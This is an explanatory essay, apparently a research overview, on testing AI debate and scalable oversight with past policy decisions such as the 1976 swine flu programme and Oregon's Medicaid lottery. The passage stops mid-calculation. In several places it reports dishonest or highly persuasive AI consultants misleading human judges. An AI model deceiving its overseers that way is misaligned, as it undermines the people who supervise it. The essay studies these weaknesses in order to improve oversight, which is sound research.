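# Past policy and strategy decisions with known outcomes as tests of AI debate and oversight

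## How AI debate is tested, and why past decisions are used as questions

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system whose answers the supervisor cannot check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, frame it as how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. The problem matters because companies train language models partly on human ratings of their outputs, and a rating is informative only when the rater can tell a true answer from one that only sounds true. In debate, one proposed remedy, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and gives a verdict.

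*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and at the end a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to rule on the one line of argument that two capable opponents thought decisive, without listing everything else that bears on the choice. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiment can show whether this holds in a given setting.

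"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment in which the judge was a program that classifies handwritten digits from a few pixels, and the debaters chose which pixels it saw. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### Tests with an answer key

Later experiments used text instead of images but kept the basic design. Researchers take questions whose answers they know, put the judge at a disadvantage to the debaters, and measure judge accuracy, which is the share of verdicts that match the reference answer used for scoring.

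*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used only questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The debaters, most of them students on New York University's debate team, could read the whole story. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software verified as genuine. Because the stories are invented, general knowledge helps little, and in 91% of the debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

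For comparison, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge may ask questions. They designed it as a worst case of training on human ratings, where the only adviser is unreliable and nobody can contradict it. Zhang and colleagues observe that people deciding whether to accept a model's answer at work are in roughly the same position as the judge. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, and dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at finding useful quotations and at lying convincingly, which hurt the debates and made the consultancies easy to judge.

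A few months later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) again found an advantage for debate, with language models as the debaters. They used the same dataset and a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, and kept the most persuasive of sixteen drafts for each argument. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. When other language models judged, the figures for the same three conditions were 76%, 54% and 48%.

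These results all concern one kind of question. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions from each and models in every role. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only on tasks where the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. When the debaters and the judge had the same information and differed only in ability, the benefit was small or absent.

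That result should make readers more cautious about the headline numbers. Consultancy is easy for debate to beat, as Kenton and colleagues concede, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. And a very capable AI adviser will have more advantages over a person than having read an article that the person has not.

### Questions without a key

Every figure so far depends on somebody knowing the answer. But many of the questions people would want such help with, such as "Should the city adopt this policy?", have no answer key. The policy's effects lie in the future, the effects of any option the city rejects will never occur, and two residents who agree about every effect may still weigh them differently. Irving and colleagues had practical choices in mind from the start, and another of their examples is whether to interview a job candidate, given her résumé. Few of the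 experiments have tested such choices. Michael and colleagues list political and ethical issues among those where debate might work differently, and Zhang and colleagues restrict their mathematical guarantees to statements with a definite truth value.

Researchers can still measure something in these debates. A label-free measure is a measure of debate quality that they compute without a reference answer, such as whether the verdict survives a swap of speaking order. Khan and colleagues rely on one called the win rate. Let a debater argue for answer *a*₁ on each of *N* questions. Its win rate is

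ω₁ = (1/*N*) × (number of questions on which the judge picks *a*₁).

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the two debaters then switch sides and the researchers average the results. They also use many such pairings to calculate an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. A high rating means that a debater is persuasive, but it doesn't show whether the judges it persuades are right.

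Khan and colleagues had an answer key, so they could check whether judges became more accurate as the AIs became more persuasive. Judge accuracy rose with more persuasive debaters but fell with more persuasive consultants. A researcher with only win rates would have seen improvement in both experiments and could not have known that accuracy was rising in one and falling in the other. Kenton and colleagues then found that the link between debaters' persuasiveness and judge accuracy was weaker on their wider set of tasks, and hard to see at all on text questions with no hidden article. A measure that doesn't use known answers therefore needs to be tested on questions that have them before anyone relies on it elsewhere, and the test is more informative the closer those questions are to the ones of real interest.

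Reading comprehension questions are not very close to the decisions that AI debate is meant to help with. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated unambiguous, and few policy questions would pass that filter. Past policy decisions are a much closer match, because somebody had to choose by a certain date, on thin evidence, with advisers who disagreed and drawbacks to each option. Historians also know at least something about the outcomes.

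A case is a test item made from such a decision. It includes the date of the decision, the options, and a case file containing only what was available on that date. It also includes the outcome and a reference answer for scoring the verdict. The American swine flu programme of 1976 left good records for most of these parts and shows how much work each one takes.

### A worked case: swine flu in March 1976

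The fullest account is *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study completed at Harvard in 1978 by Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Fineberg, a physician. In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill. One refused hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the laboratory of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four of the men, including the man who died. The virus resembled the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Hardly anyone under fifty would have had antibodies against the virus. Many specialists already expected a pandemic by the end of the decade, on the theory that pandemics came every ten or eleven years. A month of searching found one death, thirteen sick men and perhaps 500 infected recruits, all at Fort Dix, and no human-to-human transmission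 anywhere else in the world.

Those facts are easy to put in the case file, but the experts' judgments about them are harder to place. CDC's committee of outside advisers on immunisation met on 10 March and agreed that manufacturers should produce a vaccine and that officials should plan how to administer it. Most members seem to have put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but they gave these estimates to Neustadt and Fineberg in interviews long afterwards and did not argue about them at the meeting. Three days later David Sencer, CDC's director, wrote in a memorandum of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March his superior David Mathews, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

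The range of 2% to 20% would be one of the most useful facts for a debater arguing against mass vaccination. But on the decision date the committee's members had kept their estimates to themselves, so a strict case file leaves out the range and keeps Mathews's figure of one million.

The options need some reconstruction too. Sencer's memorandum listed four, ranging from doing nothing, through a minimal response that left much of the work to ordinary commercial channels, to the plan he wanted. Under that plan, the government would buy vaccine for everyone, and state clinics and private doctors would aim to vaccinate 213 million people in three months. He estimated the cost at $134 million. The memorandum did not list the option of making the vaccine and storing it until the virus appeared somewhere else.

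Russell Alexander, a professor of public health on the advisory committee, had raised that possibility on 10 March. A reporter in the room remembered him asking at what point they would stop preparing to immunise everybody and stockpile instead, and that nobody answered. CDC staff had dismissed the idea the day before. Immunity takes two weeks to develop and influenza strikes within days, so they reasoned that a stockpile would come too late in an age of air travel. James Cavanaugh, a White House aide, later asked about producing the vaccine first and deciding how to distribute it afterwards, and he got the same reply. A case that offers "vaccinate everyone", "stockpile and wait" and "do nothing" therefore reflects the advisers' disagreement more accurately than the list that went to the President, although somebody drew up those three options later.

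President Gerald Ford discussed the proposal with his advisers on Monday 22 March, which is a reasonable date to use for the decision, and announced the programme before the end of the month. He had little time because manufacturers had just finished making the next season's vaccine, and they usually slaughtered the roosters that fertilise the eggs at that point. If they did so, they could not restart production for months. Ford's aides warned him that he could not win politically, whether or not a pandemic came, but they did not warn him about serious side effects or problems with liability insurance. He later described his reasoning for going ahead as a "gamble on the side of caution".

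Vaccination began on 1 October, after delays over children's doses and over who would pay for injuries. More than 40 million civilians received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Doctors then began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and is occasionally fatal, among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December to examine the figures, and the mass campaign never resumed. Swine flu had not spread, as Neustadt and Fineberg note.

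Suppose a judge reads a debate on this case and votes for vaccinating everyone. The outcome proves that a confident forecast of an epidemic that winter would have been false, but it does not prove that the vote was wrong. An adviser who put the risk at 10%, and thought that was too high to leave the country unprotected, need not retract either judgment just because no epidemic came. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, write that if the virus had been circulating, the benefit of protection would have far outweighed the small apparent risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

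The obvious sources for the reference answer are close to the affair. Joseph Califano succeeded Mathews as Secretary early in 1977, and that February he dismissed Sencer and commissioned the Harvard study. Neustadt and Fineberg count "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided" among the programme's leading features, which suggests that Ford should have ordered the vaccine and put off the decision to use it. They acknowledge selecting among imperfect memories "with the benefit of hindsight". Sencer, writing with a former colleague, grants that the decision deserves serious debate but concludes that the government "wisely opted to put protection of the public first".

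The two accounts differ even on what CDC told its superiors. Sencer and Millar maintain that the agency deliberately underemphasised the 1918 pandemic, while Neustadt and Fineberg quote the memorandum's opening list of facts, which includes that pandemic and its 450,000 dead. A vote for vaccinating everyone would be graded correct if the answer key followed Sencer's account, but mistaken if it followed Neustadt and Fineberg's.

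Michael and colleagues had a mild version of the same problem with questions about short stories. Their judges scored points for choosing the answer the question writer had marked correct, so a debate over a faulty question became an argument about what the writer had in mind. The debaters rated about one question in ten as wholly ambiguous. In a debate over the swine flu case, the judge would be guessing what a historian had in mind.

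A past decision is a weaker test if the model has access to its outcome, whether through training data, retrieved pages or the wording of the question. This is called contamination. The 1976 programme is famous, so the training data of a model trained on much of the public web very probably includes accounts of it, and the words "Fort Dix" may be enough to identify it. Michael and colleagues thought it likely that GPT-4 had been trained on the stories they used. They saw no harm in this for debaters, who had the full text anyway, but expected it to be a problem if a model were the judge. With a past decision, it is a problem for debaters too. Their case file for the 1976 programme stops at 22 March, but the training data of the debater arguing for restraint may include the fact that no epidemic followed.

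Khan and colleagues checked their judges by showing them the question and possible answers without a debate and measuring their scores. A score well above chance over several hundred questions is a warning sign. The check reveals little on a single case, since a judge that rejects mass vaccination without seeing a debate may have remembered what happened in 1976 or may have guessed.

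## What a known outcome can and cannot settle

Historians agree on how the swine flu programme ended, but that is not enough to score a verdict on Ford's decision. "We know how it turned out" can be an answer to three separate questions: what happened (the event question), what the decision changed compared with an alternative (the effect question), and whether the decision was right (the choice question).

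The event question is easy to settle for 1976, because nobody disputes that swine flu failed to spread. Two AI systems given the case file from March 1976 could debate whether an epidemic would come by the following spring, and researchers could grade the judge's verdict without asking for anyone's opinion.

The effect question is harder, because nobody observed the winter of 1976 in a United States that had stockpiled the vaccine instead. The virus had failed to spread for more than seven months before the first injection, and the programme reached only about a fifth of the people it aimed at, so the vaccine is unlikely to explain why there was no epidemic. Stockpiling would probably have led to the same result. This is still an inference, though a stronger one than most policy cases allow. Estimating how many cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome the programme caused also requires inference.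 People develop the syndrome without any vaccine too, so the programme's harm is the number of cases beyond those that would have occurred anyway, which cannot be determined from doctors' reports alone.

Readers who accept all of this can still disagree on the choice question, as Neustadt and Fineberg do with Sencer and Millar.

### The outcome nobody observes

Statisticians usually express the effect question in terms of potential outcomes. Take one unit, such as a patient or a country, and one measure, such as deaths in the following year. Let Y(1) be the value of that measure if the decision-maker acts, and Y(0) its value under the alternative. The effect is

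Y(1) − Y(0).

Only one of the two potential outcomes ever occurs. For the United States in 1976, Y(1) is on record, but researchers have to estimate Y(0) from other evidence. To use the notation, they also have to name the alternative. If the alternative is doing nothing, the price of the vaccine is part of the effect. If it is stockpiling, the government buys the vaccine either way, so the price is not part of the effect.

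With many units, researchers can at least estimate an average. The obvious method is to compare people who got the policy with people who did not, but that comparison mixes two things:

difference between the groups = average effect on those who got the policy + selection bias.

Selection bias is the difference in average outcomes that would have existed between people who got a policy and people who didn't, even without the policy. In symbols, it is E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0], where E is an average, Y(0) is a person's outcome without the policy, and D is 1 for people who got the policy and 0 for the rest. Health insurance is a standard example. Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues (2012) note in *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* that unobserved differences between insured and uninsured people had often hampered the hundreds of earlier studies of how insurance affects health.

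A randomised trial removes selection bias on average, because chance decides who is in which group. It still depends on people dropping out at similar rates in both groups, and on one person's treatment not affecting other people's outcomes. A vaccine that slows the spread of a virus breaks that last condition. A lottery for scarce places also assigns people by chance, but it often randomises an offer that many winners never take up. To estimate the effect of taking up a place, researchers must then assume that winning affected outcomes only by leading people to take one up.

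In a natural experiment, something outside people's control, such as a border or a start date, divides them into groups. One common method compares the change over time in places with the policy to the change in places without it, assuming that both would otherwise have moved in parallel. When there is no comparison group, researchers can build a statistical counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the policy, by projecting a place's past pattern forward. This assumes that the pattern would have continued without the policy and that nothing else changed at the same time. These are strong assumptions, but this is often the only method available for a single decision by a single government.

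### The Oregon lottery

Oregon's 2008 Medicaid lottery came unusually close to supplying the missing outcome. Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2004, Oregon stopped admitting new members to the part that served able-bodied adults because it lacked money. By early 2008 it could afford another 10,000 people, but it expected many more to want a place, so it got federal permission to draw names. According to Finkelstein and colleagues, 89,824 people joined the lottery list in five weeks, and the state drew 35,169 of them in eight rounds.

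The lottery randomised the right to apply, which winners received for themselves and their households. About 60% of winners sent back an application. The state turned down about half of those, mostly because their income was too high, and in the end some 30% of winners enrolled. Comparing the enrolled winners with the losers would have brought selection bias straight back, since people who qualify and finish the paperwork differ from those who don't. The researchers compared all winners with all losers instead, and scaled up the difference. If winning raises the chance of coverage by *p*, then

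effect of coverage = (average for winners − average for losers) / *p*.

In the first year, *p* was about 0.25. Winners were 1.6 percentage points less likely than losers to have an unpaid medical bill with a collection agency, so the estimated effect of coverage is 1.6 / 0.25, or 6.4 percentage points.

The division is valid only if winning affected people solely through their own Medicaid coverage. Baicker, Taubman and colleagues (2013) state this assumption in *The Oregon Experiment*. It is plausible but not certain. *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, a short overview of the project hosted by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), mentions that winning also increased enrolment among children in the household who had already been eligible. Having insured children may reduce a parent's debt and worries whether or not the parent is insured.

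Baicker and colleagues interviewed and examined 12,229 people in the Portland area, on average 25 months after the lottery began. These are some of their estimates of what coverage did:

| Measure | Control group | Change with Medicaid | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive screen for depression | 30.0% | −9.15 points | −16.70 to −1.60 |
| Medical bills above 30% of income | 5.5% | −4.48 points | −8.26 to −0.69 |
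| Diabetes diagnosed since the lottery | 1.1% | +3.83 points | +1.93 to +5.73 |
| Elevated blood pressure | 16.3% | −1.33 points | −7.16 to +4.49 |
| High total cholesterol | 14.1% | −2.43 points | −7.75 to +2.89 |
| Annual spending on care | $3,257 | +$1,172 | +$199 to +$2,144 |

Coverage reduced depression and nearly eliminated ruinous medical bills. Baicker and colleagues found no significant effect on blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar, but that doesn't show there was none. The confidence interval for the share of people with elevated blood pressure includes a fall of 7.16 percentage points, which would be almost half the cases. Earlier clinical trials suggest that the extra diabetes medication people took should have lowered the group's average on the standard blood-sugar test by 0.05 percentage points, too little for this study to detect.

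The distinction is easily lost when findings are condensed into a reference answer. NBER's *The Value of Medicaid*, a summary of later research on the lottery, describes the earlier studies as finding "no effect on mortality or physical health". If an answer key were based on that sentence, a judge who accepted that coverage lowered blood pressure slightly would be marked wrong, although the data are compatible with a slight reduction. An average can also hide a benefit to some people. *The High-benefit Approach* describes a reanalysis in which blood pressure improved for one subgroup, but the overall figure obscured the gain because it included people who did not benefit.

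Answers can also change as new results come in. Neither the 2012 nor the 2013 paper found a significant change in emergency department visits, though the 2012 estimate did not rule out a rise of up to 25%. The later NBER overview lists significantly more emergency visits among the effects of coverage, so a test item written in 2013 would have needed correcting.

People who accept every number in the table can still disagree about whether Oregon should have expanded Medicaid. Someone who thinks of insurance as a way to improve physical health will be disappointed that two years of coverage produced no measurable gain. Baicker and colleagues point out that insurance is a financial product, and by that standard it succeeded. *About the Study*, the project's archived web page, says the estimates rule out a fall in employment of more than 4.4 percentage points, but someone worried that free coverage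 discourages work may object that this leaves room for a fall of four points.

Another question is what else the money could have done. In *The Value of Medicaid*, Finkelstein, Hendren and Luttmer (2019) used the lottery results to estimate how much recipients would be willing to pay for coverage. Their estimates ranged from $0.50 to $1.20 per dollar of what it cost to provide, depending on the approach. Many recipients might prefer cash if the low estimate is right, while the high estimate would make coverage worth more to them than it costs. They also estimated that about 60 cents of each dollar of government spending went to whoever had been covering the unpaid bills of the uninsured. Whether that money was well spent depends on who those people are and how much their interests count.

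Using Oregon's lottery to judge a national programme would raise further doubts. The people who gained coverage were a small share of the state's uninsured, so the lottery could not show what happens to waiting times when everyone gains coverage at once.

### Forecasting effects before they are published

The Oregon results have been public since 2012, so a model asked about them may reproduce them from its training data instead of predicting them. Some tests of how well models predict experiments have the same weakness. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a model on 1,261 conclusions from 276 economics papers published between 2000 and 2024. For each one, the model had to choose between the true conclusion, its reverse, and a statement that there was no relationship. It was right 78% of the time, but many of the papers may have been in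 its training data, and it had to predict only the direction of the effect.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked models to forecast the size of effects reported in papers whose results first appeared in 2026, after the models' reported knowledge cutoffs. Economists often register an experiment before the results are in by filing a public description of the treatment, the outcomes and sometimes the planned analysis. Claude Opus 5 turned these descriptions into numerical questions without seeing the results, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the questions. One question was by how many percentage points a set of pricing treatments would change the chance that a shop visitor buys something. The forecasting models answered without internet access.

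Vivalt converted all effects into standard deviations (SD), so that effects on school results and on savings could be compared on the same scale. The dataset had 3,068 forecasting targets from 39 papers, 37 of which used some form of randomisation. After a check that each question concerned the same thing as its published result, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. GPT-6 Astra has a later cutoff than the other models, so its main result uses only the 862 questions from 21 papers released since May.

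On those questions GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 for always guessing the mean effect from the other papers. Most of the effects were small, so the comparison with simple guesses is more informative than the size of the error alone. The mean squared error was 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.035 for the mean of the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Vivalt also tried a tougher baseline, which used a meta-analysis of earlier evaluations of development programmes to predict each study's effect from studies of the same kind. GPT-6 Astra did better than that too, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once Vivalt rescaled the older data to match the size of the new effects.

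The models also gave a range for each forecast that was meant to contain the published result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time, and wider ranges generally went with larger errors. Such ranges could help a judge in a debate see when a debater's estimate is unreliable.

Even here the answer key is imperfect, because each published result is an estimate with a standard error, SE. If the true effect is τ, the published estimate is τ̂ and the forecast is *f*, then on average

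(*f* − τ̂)² = (*f* − τ)² + SE².

Because the measured outcomes contain sampling noise, even a perfect forecaster would appear to make errors. On the 538 questions with a usable standard error, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.0236 as measured and 0.0145 after Vivalt subtracted the sampling noise, so noise accounted for nearly two-fifths of the measured error.

The main sample also covers only a small part of what researchers promised in their registrations. The models had written 14,103 questions, and most had no matching number in the finished paper. Vivalt also favoured studies with detailed registrations, which may be the easiest to forecast. Still, this is good evidence that models can answer some questions about a policy's effects without having seen the answer, though none of the questions were about whether anyone should adopt the policy.

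### When the answer key is itself a model

Most past decisions come without a randomised comparison, and Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) had to score policy forecasts without one in *No Note Is an Island*. They used five rule changes, made between November 2023 and October 2025, to Weibo Annotations, which lets users of the Chinese social network Weibo attach corrections to posts. In one of the changes, Weibo began paying 5 to 50 yuan for eligible corrections that it approved. Models had to predict whether each of four measures of activity, such as the number of corrections submitted, would rise, fall or stay stable in two periods after each change, days 1 to 14 and days 29 to 90, which makes 40 questions.

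To get the missing Y(0), Fan and colleagues fitted a regression to the data from before each change, with a trend and a weekly pattern, and ran it forward. The label depends on how far the observed average, M, departs from the projected average, M₀:

relative change = (M − M₀) / M₀.

The correct answer is "increase" if the change is above 20%, "decrease" if it is below −20%, and "stable" if it is in between. Suppose the regression projects 50 submissions a day and Weibo receives 58. The change is 16%, so the correct answer is "stable". If the regression had projected 48, the change would be 21% and the correct answer would be "increase", though nothing about Weibo would be different. Fan and colleagues chose the 20% band after seeing that it divided the questions into 16 increases, 13 stable and 11 decreases.

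The dates of the changes also make their outcomes hard to separate. Weibo made the first two changes on 7 November and 20 December 2023. Days 29 to 90 after the November change run from 5 December to 4 February, and the December change was also in force for about three-quarters of that period, so the November label mostly records what happened under both changes. Fan and colleagues accept that their data cannot separate a policy's effect from other events at the time, and they call the outcomes "policy-associated" rather than claiming that the policies caused them.

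GPT-6 Astra matched 67% of the labels, and twelve people familiar with the feature averaged 50%. Answering "increase" every time would have scored 40%. The model's lead may be real, but a forecaster who understood a rule change perfectly would still lose marks wherever the regression was wrong, and nobody could tell this from the score alone. A test builder could use the regression's prediction intervals to drop questions with doubtful labels, but with only five policies, few questions could be dropped.

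### From an effect to a verdict

Turning an effect into a verdict requires somebody to decide what counts. They have to fix the alternative, the outcomes that matter, the people whose outcomes matter, and an end date. They also need a rate of exchange between one outcome and another. If *e*ₖ is the effect on outcome *k*, and *w*ₖ is the value placed on one unit of it, the policy beats its alternative when

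*w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … > 0.

An experiment can estimate a policy's effects, but not how much weight each effect deserves. In the Oregon experiment, coverage increased spending on care by $1,172 a year per person and reduced positive depression screens by 9.15 per 100 people, a cost of roughly $12,800 a year for each positive screen avoided. A judge who values that result at $20,000 can approve of the expansion for this reason alone, while one who values it at $5,000 would need other benefits to justify the spending, perhaps protection from large bills. The confidence interval for the depression effect puts the cost between about $7,000 and $73,000, so even a judge who is sure how to weigh the effects may not reach a firm verdict.

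A test question can state in a phrase how to weigh outcomes. "Should Oregon have expanded Medicaid?" has no reference answer, but adding "judged by deaths averted within two years" gives it one in principle. Two years is about the longest period that Oregon's Medicaid lottery allows, because the state then offered Medicaid to the people who had lost, as one of the lead investigators told the American Society of Health Economists.

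In practice the data are too imprecise to show whether coverage reduced deaths. Finkelstein and colleagues had death records for the first part of that period, when about 0.8% of the control group died. They estimated that coverage raised the chance of being alive by 0.13 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.27. The 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to +0.7 percentage points, so coverage may have prevented most of those deaths or increased them by half. The accurate reference answer is "unknown", and the test should leave this item out.

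The swine flu case does better under a criterion like this. If the researcher counts deaths from influenza and the vaccine together up to the end of 1977, storing the vaccine was at least as good as vaccinating everyone and probably better, since there was no epidemic to prevent and the vaccine carried some risk. If the researcher instead counts the deaths that a careful adviser on 22 March 1976 would have expected, the answer could be the opposite, and the researcher would first need a probability for the epidemic. The item has to specify which count to use, since a single outcome can depend heavily on luck.

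Giving a judge the alternative, the criterion and the end date leaves only an effect to estimate, which removes the weighing of lives against money that people would also want help with. Researchers could keep some of that weighing by using a case twice with different criteria. One version of the Oregon case might use the number of families facing ruinous medical bills, which coverage reduced, and the other might use total spending on care, which coverage raised. A judge who follows the stated criterion should favour expansion in the first version and oppose it in the second, so one who votes the same way both times is probably voting on Medicaid in general.

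## Whether an outcome shows that a decision was good

Once a test question names the alternative, the criterion and the end date, researchers can mark a judge right for favouring the option that turned out better. This is fair only if that option was also the better choice on the decision date. Scoring this way uses the outcome as a substitute for decision quality, which is how good a choice was given what the decision-maker could have known at the time.

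Decision analysts have long argued against judging a decision by its outcome. People making a choice don't know what will follow, so they can only compare the options by how likely each outcome is and how much it matters. "A decision is therefore a bet", wrote the psychologist Ward Edwards, in a passage quoted in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). The result depends partly on chance, meaning whatever nobody could have foreseen at the time. Sound choices therefore sometimes end badly and poor ones well, so a single result cannot show whether a choice was sound.

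People who accept this argument can still disagree about how much chance affects outcomes. If a bridge collapses under the first lorry to cross it, the engineer probably made a mistake, because chance has little effect on whether bridges stand. It has more effect on how epidemics and confrontations between nuclear powers turn out.

### Two results that luck may explain

The absence of a swine flu pandemic makes President Ford's decision to vaccinate everyone look bad, but it is only weak evidence that the risk was low. The outside advisers' later estimates of the risk mostly lay between 2% and 20%. A winter without a pandemic had a 98% chance if the low estimate was right and an 80% chance if the high one was. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely should therefore have ended the winter only about 55% confident in the low one.

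The choice depended heavily on which estimate was nearer the truth. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the $134 million programme would prevent $2.7 billion of harm if a pandemic came and none otherwise. Leaving side effects out, it is worth buying when

probability of a pandemic × $2.7 billion > $134 million,

which means a probability above about 5%. At 20% the programme is a bargain and at 2% it is a waste, and the quiet winter of 1976 does little to settle which.

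Some criticisms of Ford don't depend on the result. Neustadt and Fineberg object that he committed himself to using the vaccine before he had to. That objection concerns the options he was given in March, so it would still apply if the virus had spread that autumn, whereas nobody would then have complained about wasted money.

In the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, a good result may have owed much to luck. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy's advisers split between bombing the sites and blockading the island. Kennedy chose the blockade, and six days after he announced it, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State who had argued for an air strike, attributed the success to "plain dumb luck" in *Esquire* in 1969.

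Acheson had an interest in saying so, since Kennedy had rejected his advice. But the claim is consistent with Kennedy's estimate of the risk. According to his aide and biographer Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. At those odds, peace was at least as likely as war, so the peaceful outcome shows little about whether the blockade was wise. A one-in-three risk of war was worth taking if the risk from an air strike was one in two, but reckless if that risk was one in ten. The air strike never took place, so nobody observed what it would have led to.

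Historians later learned that Soviet forces in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which Kennedy's advisers did not know. This is better evidence for the blockade than the peaceful ending is, because it bears directly on how dangerous an attack would have been. It still doesn't belong in the case file, and it doesn't make Kennedy's reasoning in 1962 any better.

### How people rate decisions once they know the result

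Outcome bias is judging the same decision better or worse depending on how it turned out. Baron and Hershey tested for it with raters who knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, so the outcome should not have affected their ratings.

In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. The students saw both versions of each case, spaced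 apart, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which probably reduced this difference.

A later experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, because the students might have imagined that the physician knew more than the description mentioned. Students rated each decision from −30 to 30. When a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, his decision got an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Ratings also depended on the result of a gamble he didn't take. When he took the $200, his decision got an average rating of 15.1 if the students learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if they learned that it would have won.

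In another experiment, the better outcome followed the worse decision. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let a classmate bet on their behalf. Some of them read that the classmate had bet on a red card from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary deck for a second bet. Since a red card is a reason to stay with the unknown deck and a black card is a reason to leave it, switching made more sense after a loss than after a win. Yet when the classmate won both bets, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

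Most of the people Baron and Hershey questioned agreed that results should not count. Seven of the eight students asked in the first experiment took this view, but those seven still showed the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a larger gap than in the original. Unlike Baron and Hershey's participants, most of them thought the result should count. Only 44 said it should not, and they also rated successful decisions higher.

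Neither study included a version that left out the result, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. Professional training doesn't seem to remove the effect. In *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020), legal professionals judged a company director's actions more harshly when they knew the company had gone bankrupt.

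### The case for using results anyway

Baron and Hershey accept that results are often legitimate evidence of whether a decision was good. An evaluator usually knows less than the decision-maker did, so a bad result is a clue to what the decision-maker knew or ignored. If we know only that a space shuttle had an accident, it is reasonable to start by supposing that somebody decided badly. Results also help people estimate the odds for the next decision of the same kind. They add that judging by results is most useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. The judge of an AI debate is in a similar position, because the two debaters know more than the judge and each is trying to win.

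Researchers disagree about how far this defence applies. Hershey and Baron later criticised other studies of judgment by outcomes for not showing that the practice was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that researchers can study it without first deciding whether it is a bias.

A stronger reply to the decision analysts is that luck averages out. Over many cases, decisions that were sound on the evidence should do better than decisions that were not. If decisions that meet someone's standard of soundness do no better than the rest over hundreds of cases, something is wrong with the standard.

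People who favor judging decisions by their results also have a reason to distrust judgments of reasoning when the reasoner is an AI system: a persuasive argument can sway an evaluator but cannot change the outcome, such as whether a virus spread. An evaluator who looks only at the process will give credit for a wide range of options, explicit probabilities and a plan for what might go wrong, and a persuasive model can supply all of these in support of a bad choice. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as the lone AI advisers in their experiment became more persuasive.

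The two positions are compatible, since a thousand results may be strong evidence even if a single result is weak evidence. So whether results are useful for testing AI debate depends on how many cases a test would need.

### How many cases a test would need

As a hypothetical example, suppose that sound decisions succeed 60% of the time and unsound ones 40%, and that half the decisions in a test are sound. Learning that a decision succeeded should then raise an observer's confidence that it was sound from 50% to only 60%.

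Let *a* be the probability that the judge correctly identifies whether a decision was sound. Researchers who score by results count the judge as right for approving a decision that succeeded or rejecting one that failed. When the judge is right about quality, the result agrees with the verdict 60% of the time. When the judge is wrong, it agrees 40% of the time. The measured score is therefore

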